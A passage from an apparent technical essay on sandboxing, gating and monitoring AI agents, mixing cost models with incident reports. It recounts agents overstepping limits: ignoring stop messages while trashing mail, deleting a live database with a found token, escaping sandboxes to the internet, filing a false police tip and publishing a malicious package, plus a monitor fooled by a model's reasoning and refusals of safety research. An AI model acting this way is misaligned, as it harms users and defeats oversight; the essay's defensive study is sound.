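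Because the development and live databases are now separate, Replit's checkpoint rollback restores the code and the development database together but does not change the live one. Rollback saved SaaStr's data, but a user who lost live data today would have to use a different tool.

### Summer Yue's mailbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she approved, according to her posts reproduced by Willison (2026). The agent had followed this kind of instruction on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that the software summarised the earlier part of the session to make room for more, a step called compaction, and the summary left out her instruction.

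The agent began moving messages to the trash in bulk. One of its commands targeted every inbox message from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue sent several messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling it to stop, but it carried on. She then ran to the computer running the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended its processes there.

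The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent later admitted it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Yue's posts describe how she stopped the agent but not how much mail she restored. Most of it was probably recoverable, because the agent's commands used Gmail's trash, which holds messages for 30 days, and archiving only moves a message out of the inbox. The likely loss was the time needed to sort hundreds of messages back into place.

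Yue had in effect tested the agent in a sandbox, but the result was misleading. The small inbox never filled the agent's working memory, so the fault could not appear. Letting the agent keep running on a full-sized copy of the mailbox might have revealed it. Running only the bulk command on a copy would have taken less compute and been more dependable. The command would have moved a large number of messages to the trash, which contradicted Yue's request for suggestions. The gate would have needed its own record of that request, because the agent no longer had one.

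The task required only permission to read mail, and withholding permission to move it would have prevented the incident. A short delay before each bulk command would have reduced the damage by giving Yue time to reach the computer. Keeping deleted mail in the trash for longer would have helped little.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it had a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume hosted by Railway.

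The agent searched for a credential and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume holding the live data in nine seconds. This also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but such a guess fits what it did.

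PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the rest of the data.

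Railway recovered PocketOS's data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post reproduced by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. PocketOS got all its data back, but only after three days of disruption. The bookings that businesses had re-entered over the weekend presumably also had to be reconciled with the recovered ones.

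An undo window would have helped most. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion, but its API, the interface programs use to send requests, deleted volumes immediately. Crane contacted Railway's management within 10 minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour window would have left ample time to cancel it. Railway has since applied the same delay to API deletions and backup deletions.

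Crane complains that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but that its interface made the broadest token the easiest to create. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS used its token to manage web addresses, probably including those of its live service, and a token that could reach the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. A reliable limit would have had to restrict both what the token could do and where it could be used.

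The agent was already working in an environment meant to protect the live data, and it got out by using a token it found on the same computer. Keeping the token off that computer, or blocking the agent's access to Railway's API, would have kept it in. Rehearsing the deletion in a sandbox would have been harder, because the deletion took place on Railway's servers. A copy of PocketOS's code and database would not have shown the effect, so the sandbox would have needed a simulation of Railway that recorded which volume held live data. A gate that checked the request could have blocked it with much less effort, since the request named the deletion function and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

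PocketOS recovered its data because Railway chose to look for it and had a copy. Another customer, docrocket-mad, later asked Railway for similar help in the 2026 forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after deleting database tables by mistake. Someone who may not work for Railway replied that nothing could be done without backups that the customer had made or enabled. The customer then cited the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway's engineers to look into the case. Railway's new 48-hour delay might not have helped, because it covers the deletion of a whole volume and these tables were deleted inside one. When estimating r, a company should count only the recovery its provider promises, because any further help is uncertain.

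### The rules compared

| Action | Undo window | Who can reverse it | Cost of reversal | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email held by Gmail's Undo Send | 5 to 30 seconds | Sender | A short delay | Nothing |
| Email within one organisation on Exchange Online | 365 days by default | Sender, if the administrator permits recall | A few minutes | What readers learned, and copies forwarded by hand or outside |
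| Exchange Online email to another organisation | None, unless the recipient's organisation has opted in | Sender, with that organisation's permission | A few minutes | What readers learned, and forwarded copies |
| Public post on X | No time limit | Account owner | One manual deletion per post | Copied text, posts with added comments, copies on other sites |
| Card payment before collection | Until the merchant collects the money | Merchant | Usually nothing | A hold on the money, for up to a few days |
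| Card refund | Set by the merchant or by consumer law | Merchant, who may refuse unless the buyer has a right to return | Possible return costs | Money tied up until the refund arrives |
| Card chargeback | Usually 120 days | Buyer's bank, on recognised grounds | Time and evidence | The merchant may contest it |
| ACH transfer | Five banking days after settlement | Sender, for listed errors | Staff time and any bank fee | A loss if the recipient's account is empty or closed |
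| Wire | Until the receiving bank accepts it | Sender; afterwards only with the bank's agreement | Staff time and any bank fee | The whole loss if the request fails |
| FedNow payment | None | Recipient's side, on request | Staff time | The whole loss if the request fails |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | None | Whoever controls the receiving address | A network fee | The whole loss if the recipient refuses |
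| Payment induced by fraud in the UK | 13 months to claim | Nobody; payment firms reimburse eligible victims | Up to £100 | Losses above £85,000 |
| Deleted Gmail message | 30 days, then 25 more in business accounts | User, then administrator | Staff time | Missed messages in the meantime |
| Live database on Replit | 7 days by default, up to 28 on some plans | Owner or authorised editors | Storage fees and staff time | Loss of changes made since the restored moment |
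| Deleted volume on Railway | 48 hours | Customer | Possible downtime | Business lost during the outage |

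## Building a sandbox close enough to the real system

In the office example, a sandbox run flags 90% of wrong deletions. A real sandbox can do that only if it reproduces the parts of the company's systems where mistakes would show up. Closer copies cost more to build, and whether they are worth it depends mostly on how much harm a wrong action could do.

For the permanent deletion, each percentage point of the detection rate d is worth $10 a run. If d were below about 82%, a clean result would no longer justify the deletion, so the company should block it and save the cost of the run. Even a free, quick check that caught 60% of wrong deletions would therefore be useless by itself. For the recoverable deletion, a percentage point is worth only 69 cents. The same check, with the usual 5% of false alarms, would bring in $159 on average, compared with $127 for allowing the deletion unchecked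 and $174 for the $5 run on a good copy.

### Dry runs

A dry run lists the changes a call would make, without making them. The company could run a search with the agent's filter instead of a deletion and find that it matches 12,000 records, 340 of which belong to customers with open orders. The search takes seconds and doesn't need a copy of the system. It can show that the filter picks out the wrong customers, but not what would happen if their records were deleted. The billing program might fail without those records, or the database might refuse to delete some of them and leave the job half done.

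A dry run also lists only the effects that its developer thought to include. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool whose description says it writes text to a file but omits that it also logs the text's size. They propose analysing a tool's code to find every way it could affect files or the network. The analysis can't tell which file a call will change if the name arrives only with the call, so by itself it would reject many harmless calls. It also requires the tool's code, which a company often can't get if the tool runs on someone else's server.

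*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes agents that write out a whole plan before taking any step, so that a person or another model can check it. A model that checks the plan should differ from the planner, or at least have different instructions, because otherwise it may repeat the planner's mistakes. A reviewer could see from the plan that the office agent intends to empty the 30-day store of deleted records right after the deletion. But the plan contains no results, so it wouldn't show that the filter matches 12,000 records instead of the 200 the agent expects.

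### Copies and branches

A copy-on-write branch initially shares all its data with the original. When the agent deletes or edits something in the branch, the system stores a separate version of that part and leaves the original as it was. Branching a huge set of files is therefore as quick as branching a small one. Wang (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, reports that creating a branch of any size takes under 350 microseconds, and merging a small change back takes under a millisecond. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves and restores running programs along with their files, also within milliseconds. The software in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* is slower, adding about 1.8 seconds per operation, an overhead of 14.5%. That delay doesn't matter for a deletion that can wait an hour, so nearly all of the $5 in the office example would be spent on inspecting the result.

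On a branch, the company can carry out the deletion, then run the billing program, look for orders that no longer have a customer, and compare the monthly totals. These tests find mistakes that a dry run misses, provided the branch contains whatever the mistake affects. If the agent's filter wrongly included 50 customers who order by telephone, a smaller copy with a random 1% of the customers would have a 60% chance of containing none of them. Summer Yue's small test inbox had the same weakness.

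*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out that agents use files, program memory and sometimes outside services as well as databases, and that branching too few of these produces inconsistent results. If the company copied a program but left its connection to the live database open, the rehearsal would delete the real records. Copying everything avoids this problem but uses too many resources. The paper's software therefore branches individual components where it can and the whole operating environment otherwise.

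The company can't branch a service that belongs to someone else. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles such services by recording a compensating action for each change, such as restoring a database row's original values. Database and system-administration tasks took 1% to 3% longer with this system. But each change happens on the real service first, where other people may see it, so the company can use this method to recover from mistakes but not to test an action beforehand.

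### Replacing outside services

A mock is a small program that takes the place of an outside service and returns prepared replies. With a mock mail server, the company could discover that the deletion triggers a farewell message to all 12,000 customers, and read the message, without sending it to anyone. A mock can't reproduce behaviour of the real service that the mock's developer didn't know about. For example, the real mail service might suspend the company's account after the first thousand messages, while the mock accepts them all.

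Writing a mock for every service takes a lot of work, so researchers have had language models make up the replies. In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023), GPT-4 read a tool's description and the agent's call, then wrote what the tool might have returned. This let developers test an agent with tools that didn't exist yet. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures ToolEmu found could happen in reality. Petri, an auditing program that Anthropic released in 2025, uses a model to simulate users as well as tools.

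A simulated tool can show what an agent will attempt over many steps, including how it reacts to an error message or a refusal. It is much less useful for checking facts. If the office agent queried a simulated database for customers with open orders, the simulator would generate a plausible but made-up list.

A sandbox with read-only access to the live service can look up real orders and bookings, but it can't show the result of changing them. Later steps can therefore become inconsistent with earlier ones. For example, after a simulated cancellation, the airline's real system would still list the booking, and the agent might try to cancel it again.

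### OpenAI's test of simulated tools

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods at OpenAI. To forecast a new model's behavior before releasing it, they took records of an older model's work and had the new model produce the next turn. With real tools, the new model could have leaked data or damaged systems during the test, so another model, GPT-5.4, simulated the tools.

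The researchers used about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI's employees had worked with Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of calls and replies from other runs
- read-only access to network services

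In a test of realism, a model based on GPT-5.4 received one real and one simulated continuation of the same run, in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid appeared to help by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

This is strong evidence that simulated tools can look real, at least to a model of the same kind as the simulator, but weaker evidence that their replies are correct. Plausible replies may be enough for studying how a model tends to behave, but a gate deciding on one deletion needs correct replies. If a simulator wrongly reported that none of the customers had open orders, the deletion would look safe. The gate would also lack the record of an original run, since the proposed call has never run.

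In the same paper, an unfaithful environment hid a fault. The researchers used ordinary ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one, and estimate that their largest error would otherwise have been about 2.5-fold. Models took this test environment for a test far less often than they do standard evaluations, so a sandbox can seem real to a model and still miss most instances of a fault.

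### Live connections and leaks

A sandbox can't reproduce replies that outsiders haven't given yet. If the office agent emails customers to ask whether they want to keep their accounts, the sandbox can show the email but not the answers. Having a language model play an angry customer helps test how the agent handles complaints, but it doesn't show how many customers would complain. To find that out, the company has to email some real customers, perhaps 50, before it contacts the rest. The gate should assess this small mailing as a real action.

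Connecting the sandbox to the internet provides real replies, but the agent's actions then have real effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several examples. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

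Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later. The tip did little harm only because it was marked as spam and never reached the detectives.

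More careful instructions might have prevented that tip, but they can't be relied on to contain an agent. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents (Europa Press, *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026).

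A sandbox can also be online by accident. In the four break-ins during cybersecurity tests, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate review that found sandbox misconfigurations the company's models had used, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

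The cost of a sandbox run therefore has to include the expected harm from leaks:

c = cost of running and inspecting + (probability of a leak × average harm from a leak)

Suppose the office runs its billing program on the copy to see whether it still works after the deletion. If the copy is still connected to the real payment service, the program will charge customers a second time, even if the deletion was right. If such a leak cost $20,000 in refunds and complaints and happened in 1% of runs, it would add $200 to c. That is far more than the $86 that a run is worth for the permanent deletion, so the company should block the deletion without a run. A run is worth doing only if fewer than 0.41% of runs leak.

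The company would need about 740 clean runs to show that leaks are that rare. It is much cheaper to cut every outgoing connection by default, then add mocks for the few services the test needs. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about 0.002%, which would add only 43 cents here. But that rate covers only break-ins, not duplicate charges or false tips.

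### Holding the real action

A gate can also hold the real action in a queue, often called an outbox, until someone releases it, instead of rehearsing the action first. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. It makes the agent's reversible changes on a copy and puts the agent's outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It then checks them all together and either applies the changes and releases the messages and requests, or discards everything.

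Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single call. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the engineers on call. Each step is normal, but the message may give away the key. They tested 45 risky tasks, all of which led to a forbidden effect when nothing intervened. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because the test covered only 45 tasks, Cordon's true miss rate could be as high as 6%. Undoing the changes on the copy took about 4 milliseconds.

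A reviewer can read an email held in the outbox and check its recipients, but can't see its consequences, because the outbox doesn't simulate them. Holding the email for an extra hour helps only if someone checks it in that time. By the earlier model, a one-hour hold would catch 63% of wrong emails if the company noticed them after an hour on average. But the company notices many of those mistakes because the recipient replies, which can't happen while the email is held.

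The delay between authorising a card payment and collecting the money works as a similar hold. If the company is the merchant, it can let its agent authorise charges and have an employee approve their collection, but when the company is the buyer, the merchant controls the timing. The hold also has a real effect, since the buyer can't spend the money in the meantime.

Held actions can go out of date. A payment reminder released a day late might reach a customer who has paid since the agent wrote it.

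### From the copy to the real system

Sandbox results go out of date because the real system can change between the check and the moment the action takes effect. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. After a clean run, the company can proceed in three ways.

| Method | If one of the customers has ordered since the run | If the agent would now choose differently |
|---|---|---|
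| Apply the recorded changes | The company deletes the customer anyway | The agent takes no part, so nothing changes |
| Check that the state is unchanged, then apply them | The gate skips that customer or stops | The agent takes no part, so nothing changes |
| Run the agent afresh | The agent may notice the order | The company gets a deletion that nobody has inspected |

The gate applies the recorded changes by saving the ID numbers of the 12,000 records that disappeared from the copy and deleting only those records from the real system. Rerunning the agent's original command could delete additional records, because a filter such as "no login for 24 months" matches more customers as time passes.

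The check has to cover the facts that made the deletion look right. If the database stores orders separately, a customer's own record may look unchanged after a new order. But the check shouldn't cover the whole database, which in a busy company changes every few seconds. Suppose six of the 12,000 customers become active on an average day. If the gate stops whenever any of the 12,000 has changed, it has a 78% chance of going ahead after an hour but only a 0.25% chance after a day. A gate that checks each customer separately could still go ahead after a day, skipping about six and deleting the rest.

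Skipping is safe only when the changes don't depend on one another. If a task moves money between two accounts, the gate has to apply both changes or neither. Wang's system avoids such conflicts by letting only the first branch merge its changes when several start from the same original, which makes all the others invalid. An overseer who follows this rule would have to rehearse any other pending action again.

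Running the agent again makes sense when the situation has changed so much that the recorded changes no longer fit. But the agent may be misled because its conversation includes a deletion that happened only on the copy. Guo and colleagues handle a similar problem after a rollback by adding a description of the restored state to the conversation while keeping the record of what the agent tried.

The fresh run may also produce a different call, and even a small chance of this can cancel the benefit of the rehearsal. Suppose that after 10% of clean runs the agent deletes a different set of records, and this new set has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the gate allows the second call without checking it, the average value of sandboxing the permanent deletion falls from $81 to about −$2, slightly worse than blocking. If the gate compares the second call with the rehearsed one and sandboxes the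 new call whenever they differ, the average is about $80.

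## What a sandbox run reveals about intent

A sandbox run shows an action's effects but not the agent's reason for it. When the office agent's deletion runs on a copy of the database, the company can see which 12,000 records disappeared, which programs then failed and which messages the system tried to send. An employee still has to infer why the agent chose those records, and the same deletions may result from an honest mistake, an instruction planted by an outsider or an undisclosed aim.

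A full record of an action's effects may not show why the agent took it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used it to try to win over the maintainer of a real project. AISI knows what the agent did but is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison.

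Observers can also see bad intent where there is none. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company. A language model that graded the runs flagged a small share as sabotage. The researchers read some of the flagged runs and judged each one a false alarm. Most of the models' imperfect work had a reasonable justification, and the researchers' best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

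### What each reason leaves behind

An honest mistake usually shows in the list of changes. For example, if an agent was asked to remove inactive customers, a reviewer can see that customers with open orders are missing without knowing how the agent interpreted "inactive".

A sandbox run can reveal a planted instruction when the agent sends data to a recipient, or uses it for a purpose, that the request doesn't explain. An agent asked to tidy a database has no reason to email the customer list to an outside address, so if it tries to do so in the sandbox, that is strong evidence of a planted instruction. The evidence is weaker when the planted instruction resembles the task. If a customer who owes money writes "treat this account as inactive" in a support message, the only effect may be one more deleted record, which looks like an ordinary filtering error.

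An undisclosed aim is harder to detect. In a continued run, the agent has to act on the aim in the sandbox, the effects have to appear before the run ends, and someone has to recognise them as wrong. If each of these three steps had a 50% chance, the run would reveal the aim one time in eight. In a single-call run, the agent can't hold back, but if it wants to delete only a few records, the copy may pass all the company's tests without them.

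### One detection rate for three reasons

The example's 90% detection rate could come from the invented mix below, which covers 100,000 deletions like this one. Each reason has its own likelihood ratio, the same kind of factor used earlier to update p.

| The deletion is | Number | Share flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a clean run | Number with a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
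| Right | 98,000 | 5% | | | 93,100 |
| An honest mistake | 1,700 | 95% | 19 | 1/19 | 85 |
| The result of a planted instruction | 200 | 90% | 18 | 1/9.5 | 20 |
| The result of an undisclosed aim | 100 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 95 |
| Wrong for any reason | 2,000 | 90% | 18 | 1/9.5 | 200 |

A clean sandbox run lowers the chance that a deletion is an honest mistake from 1.7% to 0.09%, but the chance that it serves an undisclosed aim stays at 0.1%. The run flags deletions that serve an undisclosed aim exactly as often as correct ones, so its result can't distinguish between them. Undisclosed aims cause 5% of all wrong deletions in the table and 48% of those the run doesn't flag.

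With this mix, the company should still sandbox the permanent deletion and can expect the usual $81. But if undisclosed aims caused more than about 14% of wrong deletions, the average detection rate would fall below 82%, and the company should block the deletion. An agent that picks records deliberately could also do more harm by choosing the ones the company most needs. If those deletions cost $150,000 each instead of $50,000, sandboxing would lose $14 on average.

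A company can plant mistakes in a test database and measure how many are detected, but it has few real examples of undisclosed aims to test against. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, which made their grader hard to tune. They also warn that a model might sabotage work only when it is confident it won't be caught.

### How long a run must last

Security researchers run suspected malware in a sandbox and record what it does, and they have long had to decide how much time to give each run. In a large 2021 study of this question, *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues ran 100,000 Windows programs, 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each.

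The first two minutes covered 98% of the code that ran at any point. Programs that kept running still made requests to the operating system at a steady rate, but mostly by repeating the same code. A classifier that separated malicious programs from harmless ones did about as well with one minute of data as with ten.

A single run typically executed only 10% to 40% of a program's code, so these results don't mean that two minutes reveal nearly everything a program can do. One family of banking malware looked for particular programs to attack, found none in the sandbox and quit, so a longer run would have shown nothing more. The study also leaves out about a tenth of the programs because they did too little when run, and some of those may have detected the sandbox.

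How long a sandbox run should last depends on what the analyst wants to know. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with runs of up to an hour. The first five minutes showed 95% of the network protocols the programs used but only 23.6% of the addresses they contacted.

The two-minute figure doesn't apply to AI agents. A program's code is finite, so an analyst can estimate how much of it hasn't run yet. An agent chooses each action in response to everything that has happened so far, and nobody has a list of what it might do. A long, uneventful sandbox run is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a program.

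The most serious of the four incidents that Anthropic investigated shows how late harm can come. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. It reached the real internet at about its 30th action, and by the 70th it had decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. It published one after about 1,400 actions, and 15 outside systems then installed it. A sandbox run of 1,000 actions would have ended before the package was published, but a reviewer who looked for the first step outside the task could have stopped the run by the 70th action.

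*StepSafe* (2026) points out that existing training data for safety monitors labels a run or a step as unsafe, but doesn't mark where the risk first becomes visible or the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents harm. A sandbox run has to continue until the risk becomes visible, and the gate has to act while stopping the agent can still prevent harm. *JANUS* (2026) trains a monitor to predict harm from the early steps, which could allow shorter runs.

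What came before the call matters too. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long stretch of harmless conversation, the user tells the agent to resume the job and doesn't repeat the rule. The researchers tested 103 such tasks with a short or a long history, and with the rule repeated or not. These are the shares of runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule:

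| | Rule repeated | Rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Six other models broke the rule in 9% to 31% of runs when the history was long and nobody repeated the rule. A sandbox run that started with a fresh conversation would have missed most of these failures, so the gate should start the run from a copy of the agent's history. The long histories in this test were only about 6,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, and a working agent can accumulate far more.

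Shen and colleagues also show how a small risk adds up, by the same arithmetic as the earlier bound for clean cases. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 opportunities, but only a 5% chance in a run with five. The company would need about 300 opportunities to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation.

Repeating the rule takes much less compute than such a long run. The researchers built a system that stores a user's rules separately, adds the relevant ones when a task resumes and checks each action against them. With this system, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs with long histories. Those runs cover only 103 different tasks, so the true rate of violations could still be as high as 3%.

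### Repeating a run

Repeating a sandbox run helps when chance decides whether the run exposes a problem. If each run independently exposes it 30% of the time, three runs expose it 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. But a 30% detection rate could mean that the sandbox always exposes 30% of problems and never the others, in which case three runs would still expose only 30%. To find out which is true, the company can repeatedly run a set of actions it knows to be wrong and check whether the sandbox misses the same ones each time.

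The likelihood ratios in the earlier table show the same limit. Three independent clean runs would divide the odds of an honest mistake by 19³, or almost 7,000. No number of clean runs would change the odds of an undisclosed aim, because its ratio is 1. Repetition also adds false alarms. If the gate blocked the deletion whenever any of three independent runs raised a flag, it would block 14% of correct deletions instead of 5%.

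An outsider often can't tell whether an agent's choices are independent of each other. In another of the incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model broke into real systems but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic replayed the run from that point many times, and the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the same reasoning led it to carry on each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

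Averages over many decisions can be more stable than the result for any single decision. When Liu and colleagues repeated their cloning experiment, the best choice at a given decision point often changed, but the best single fixed policy was the same in all three repetitions. Their analysis shows that the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. This too assumes the runs are independent.

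### Changing one fact

Repeated runs show how often an agent does something. The company can learn what the behaviour depends on by comparing two versions of a situation that differ in one fact.

Suppose 40 of the 12,000 records contain complaints about the agent. The company makes a second copy of the database in which the same complaints are about a printer, and has the agent choose again which records to delete. Rerunning the original command wouldn't work, because a filter based on login dates would pick the same records from both copies. Say the agent selects the 40 records for deletion in 14 of 20 runs with the original complaints and in 3 of 20 with the printer complaints. If the subject of the complaints made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 experiments.

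The company can then conclude that the subject of the complaints affects what the agent deletes. It can't yet conclude that the agent is protecting itself, because the agent might have mistaken complaints about itself for test data. The company could test that explanation with another pair of runs in which the records clearly come from real customers.

Other changes test for the other reasons. If the agent no longer emails an outside address once the company removes one document from its reading, the document probably caused the email. If the agent spares customers who order by telephone after someone tells it that such customers count as active, it had probably misunderstood the request. The inbox experiment supports a similar conclusion, because GPT-5.5 usually followed the rule when the user repeated it. But an agent that broke rules only when nobody mentioned them would produce the same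 results.

Both versions should start from the same saved state. Liu and colleagues give the reason with the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

A and B are the outcomes of the two versions. If the same starting conditions tend to make both outcomes good or both bad, their covariance is positive and the difference between them is less noisy.

Anthropic used this method to investigate its incidents. It edited one part of a transcript, let the model continue from there and compared the results with unedited replays.

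| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that its target was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that a server was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
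| Unreleased model | Replaced a real company's name with an invented one | It stopped in none of the replays instead of 5.5% |
| Unreleased model | Allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked significantly less often |

Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Its response to the clues suggests that it made an honest but reckless mistake about what it was authorized to do. The unreleased model was ready to give up, which suggests that it attacked other systems largely because it couldn't finish its task and had no way to end it.

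The results for Mythos 5 are more worrying. Signs that the target was real changed the model's statements without changing its actions, so its stated belief in a simulation probably wasn't why it continued. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as private (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). One of Anthropic's monitors missed the incident because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

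Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these replays. An edited transcript may not resemble anything the model would meet in practice, and a model that has already behaved badly in the transcript may simply continue the pattern.

Souly and colleagues changed whole scenarios instead of transcripts. They varied the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the research could lead to the model's replacement, and whether the model worked alone. Two Claude models often refused to help, mainly because of the research's purpose. Removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate. This is evidence against self-preservation as the main cause of the refusals, although the models sometimes objected to being involved in their own training.

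Changing only one fact between two versions of a test is difficult when another model simulates the user. In some of these tests, the simulated user turned a harmless task about improving mathematical ability into one about giving pupils the answers to their homework, which the tested models sometimes refused. Finding no difference between the two versions can also mislead, since an agent that recognises both as tests may behave well in both.

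### Whether the reason matters

A company can judge a single call by its effects alone if the gate applies the changes recorded in the sandbox, because the agent takes no further part. Losing the wrong 12,000 records does the same damage whatever the agent intended, and knowing its reason would help only by suggesting which records to check more closely.

The objection fails when the company uses the run to decide how far to trust the agent's later calls. The run can't show the effects of calls the agent hasn't chosen yet, and what the company should expect from them depends on why the agent attempted the deletion. If the filter was wrong, correcting it fixes later deletions that use it. If the agent followed a planted instruction, the company has to remove the document and check everything the agent did after reading it. If the agent had an undisclosed aim, that aim could affect any later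 call that gives the agent a chance to pursue it, so the company should withdraw the agent's permissions until it knows more.

A clean run is also weaker evidence about the agent's intent than about the deletion. An agent with an undisclosed aim unrelated to customer records may still delete the right ones, and the earlier table would count that as a right deletion. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has such an aim and will eventually cause a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $50 per agent, and it is still $50 after 100 clean runs on deletions unrelated to that aim. The company would do better to spend its money on paired runs that test likely motives, or to narrow the agent's permissions, which limits the loss whatever its cause.

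Suspecting the wrong reason also does harm. A company that acted on every sabotage flag from Souly and colleagues' grader would have stopped trusting models that had probably just misunderstood their task. Of the 6,700 deletions that the sandbox flags in the earlier table, 4,900 are right, 1,615 are honest mistakes, 180 follow planted instructions and only 5 serve an undisclosed aim. An employee who sees a flag should therefore check the filter before suspecting the agent.

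## When agents recognise the sandbox

The 90% detection rate in the office example assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the sandbox as it would on the real system. An agent that recognises the sandbox might behave better there, which hides wrong actions and lowers d. It might instead behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, which raises the false alarm rate f.

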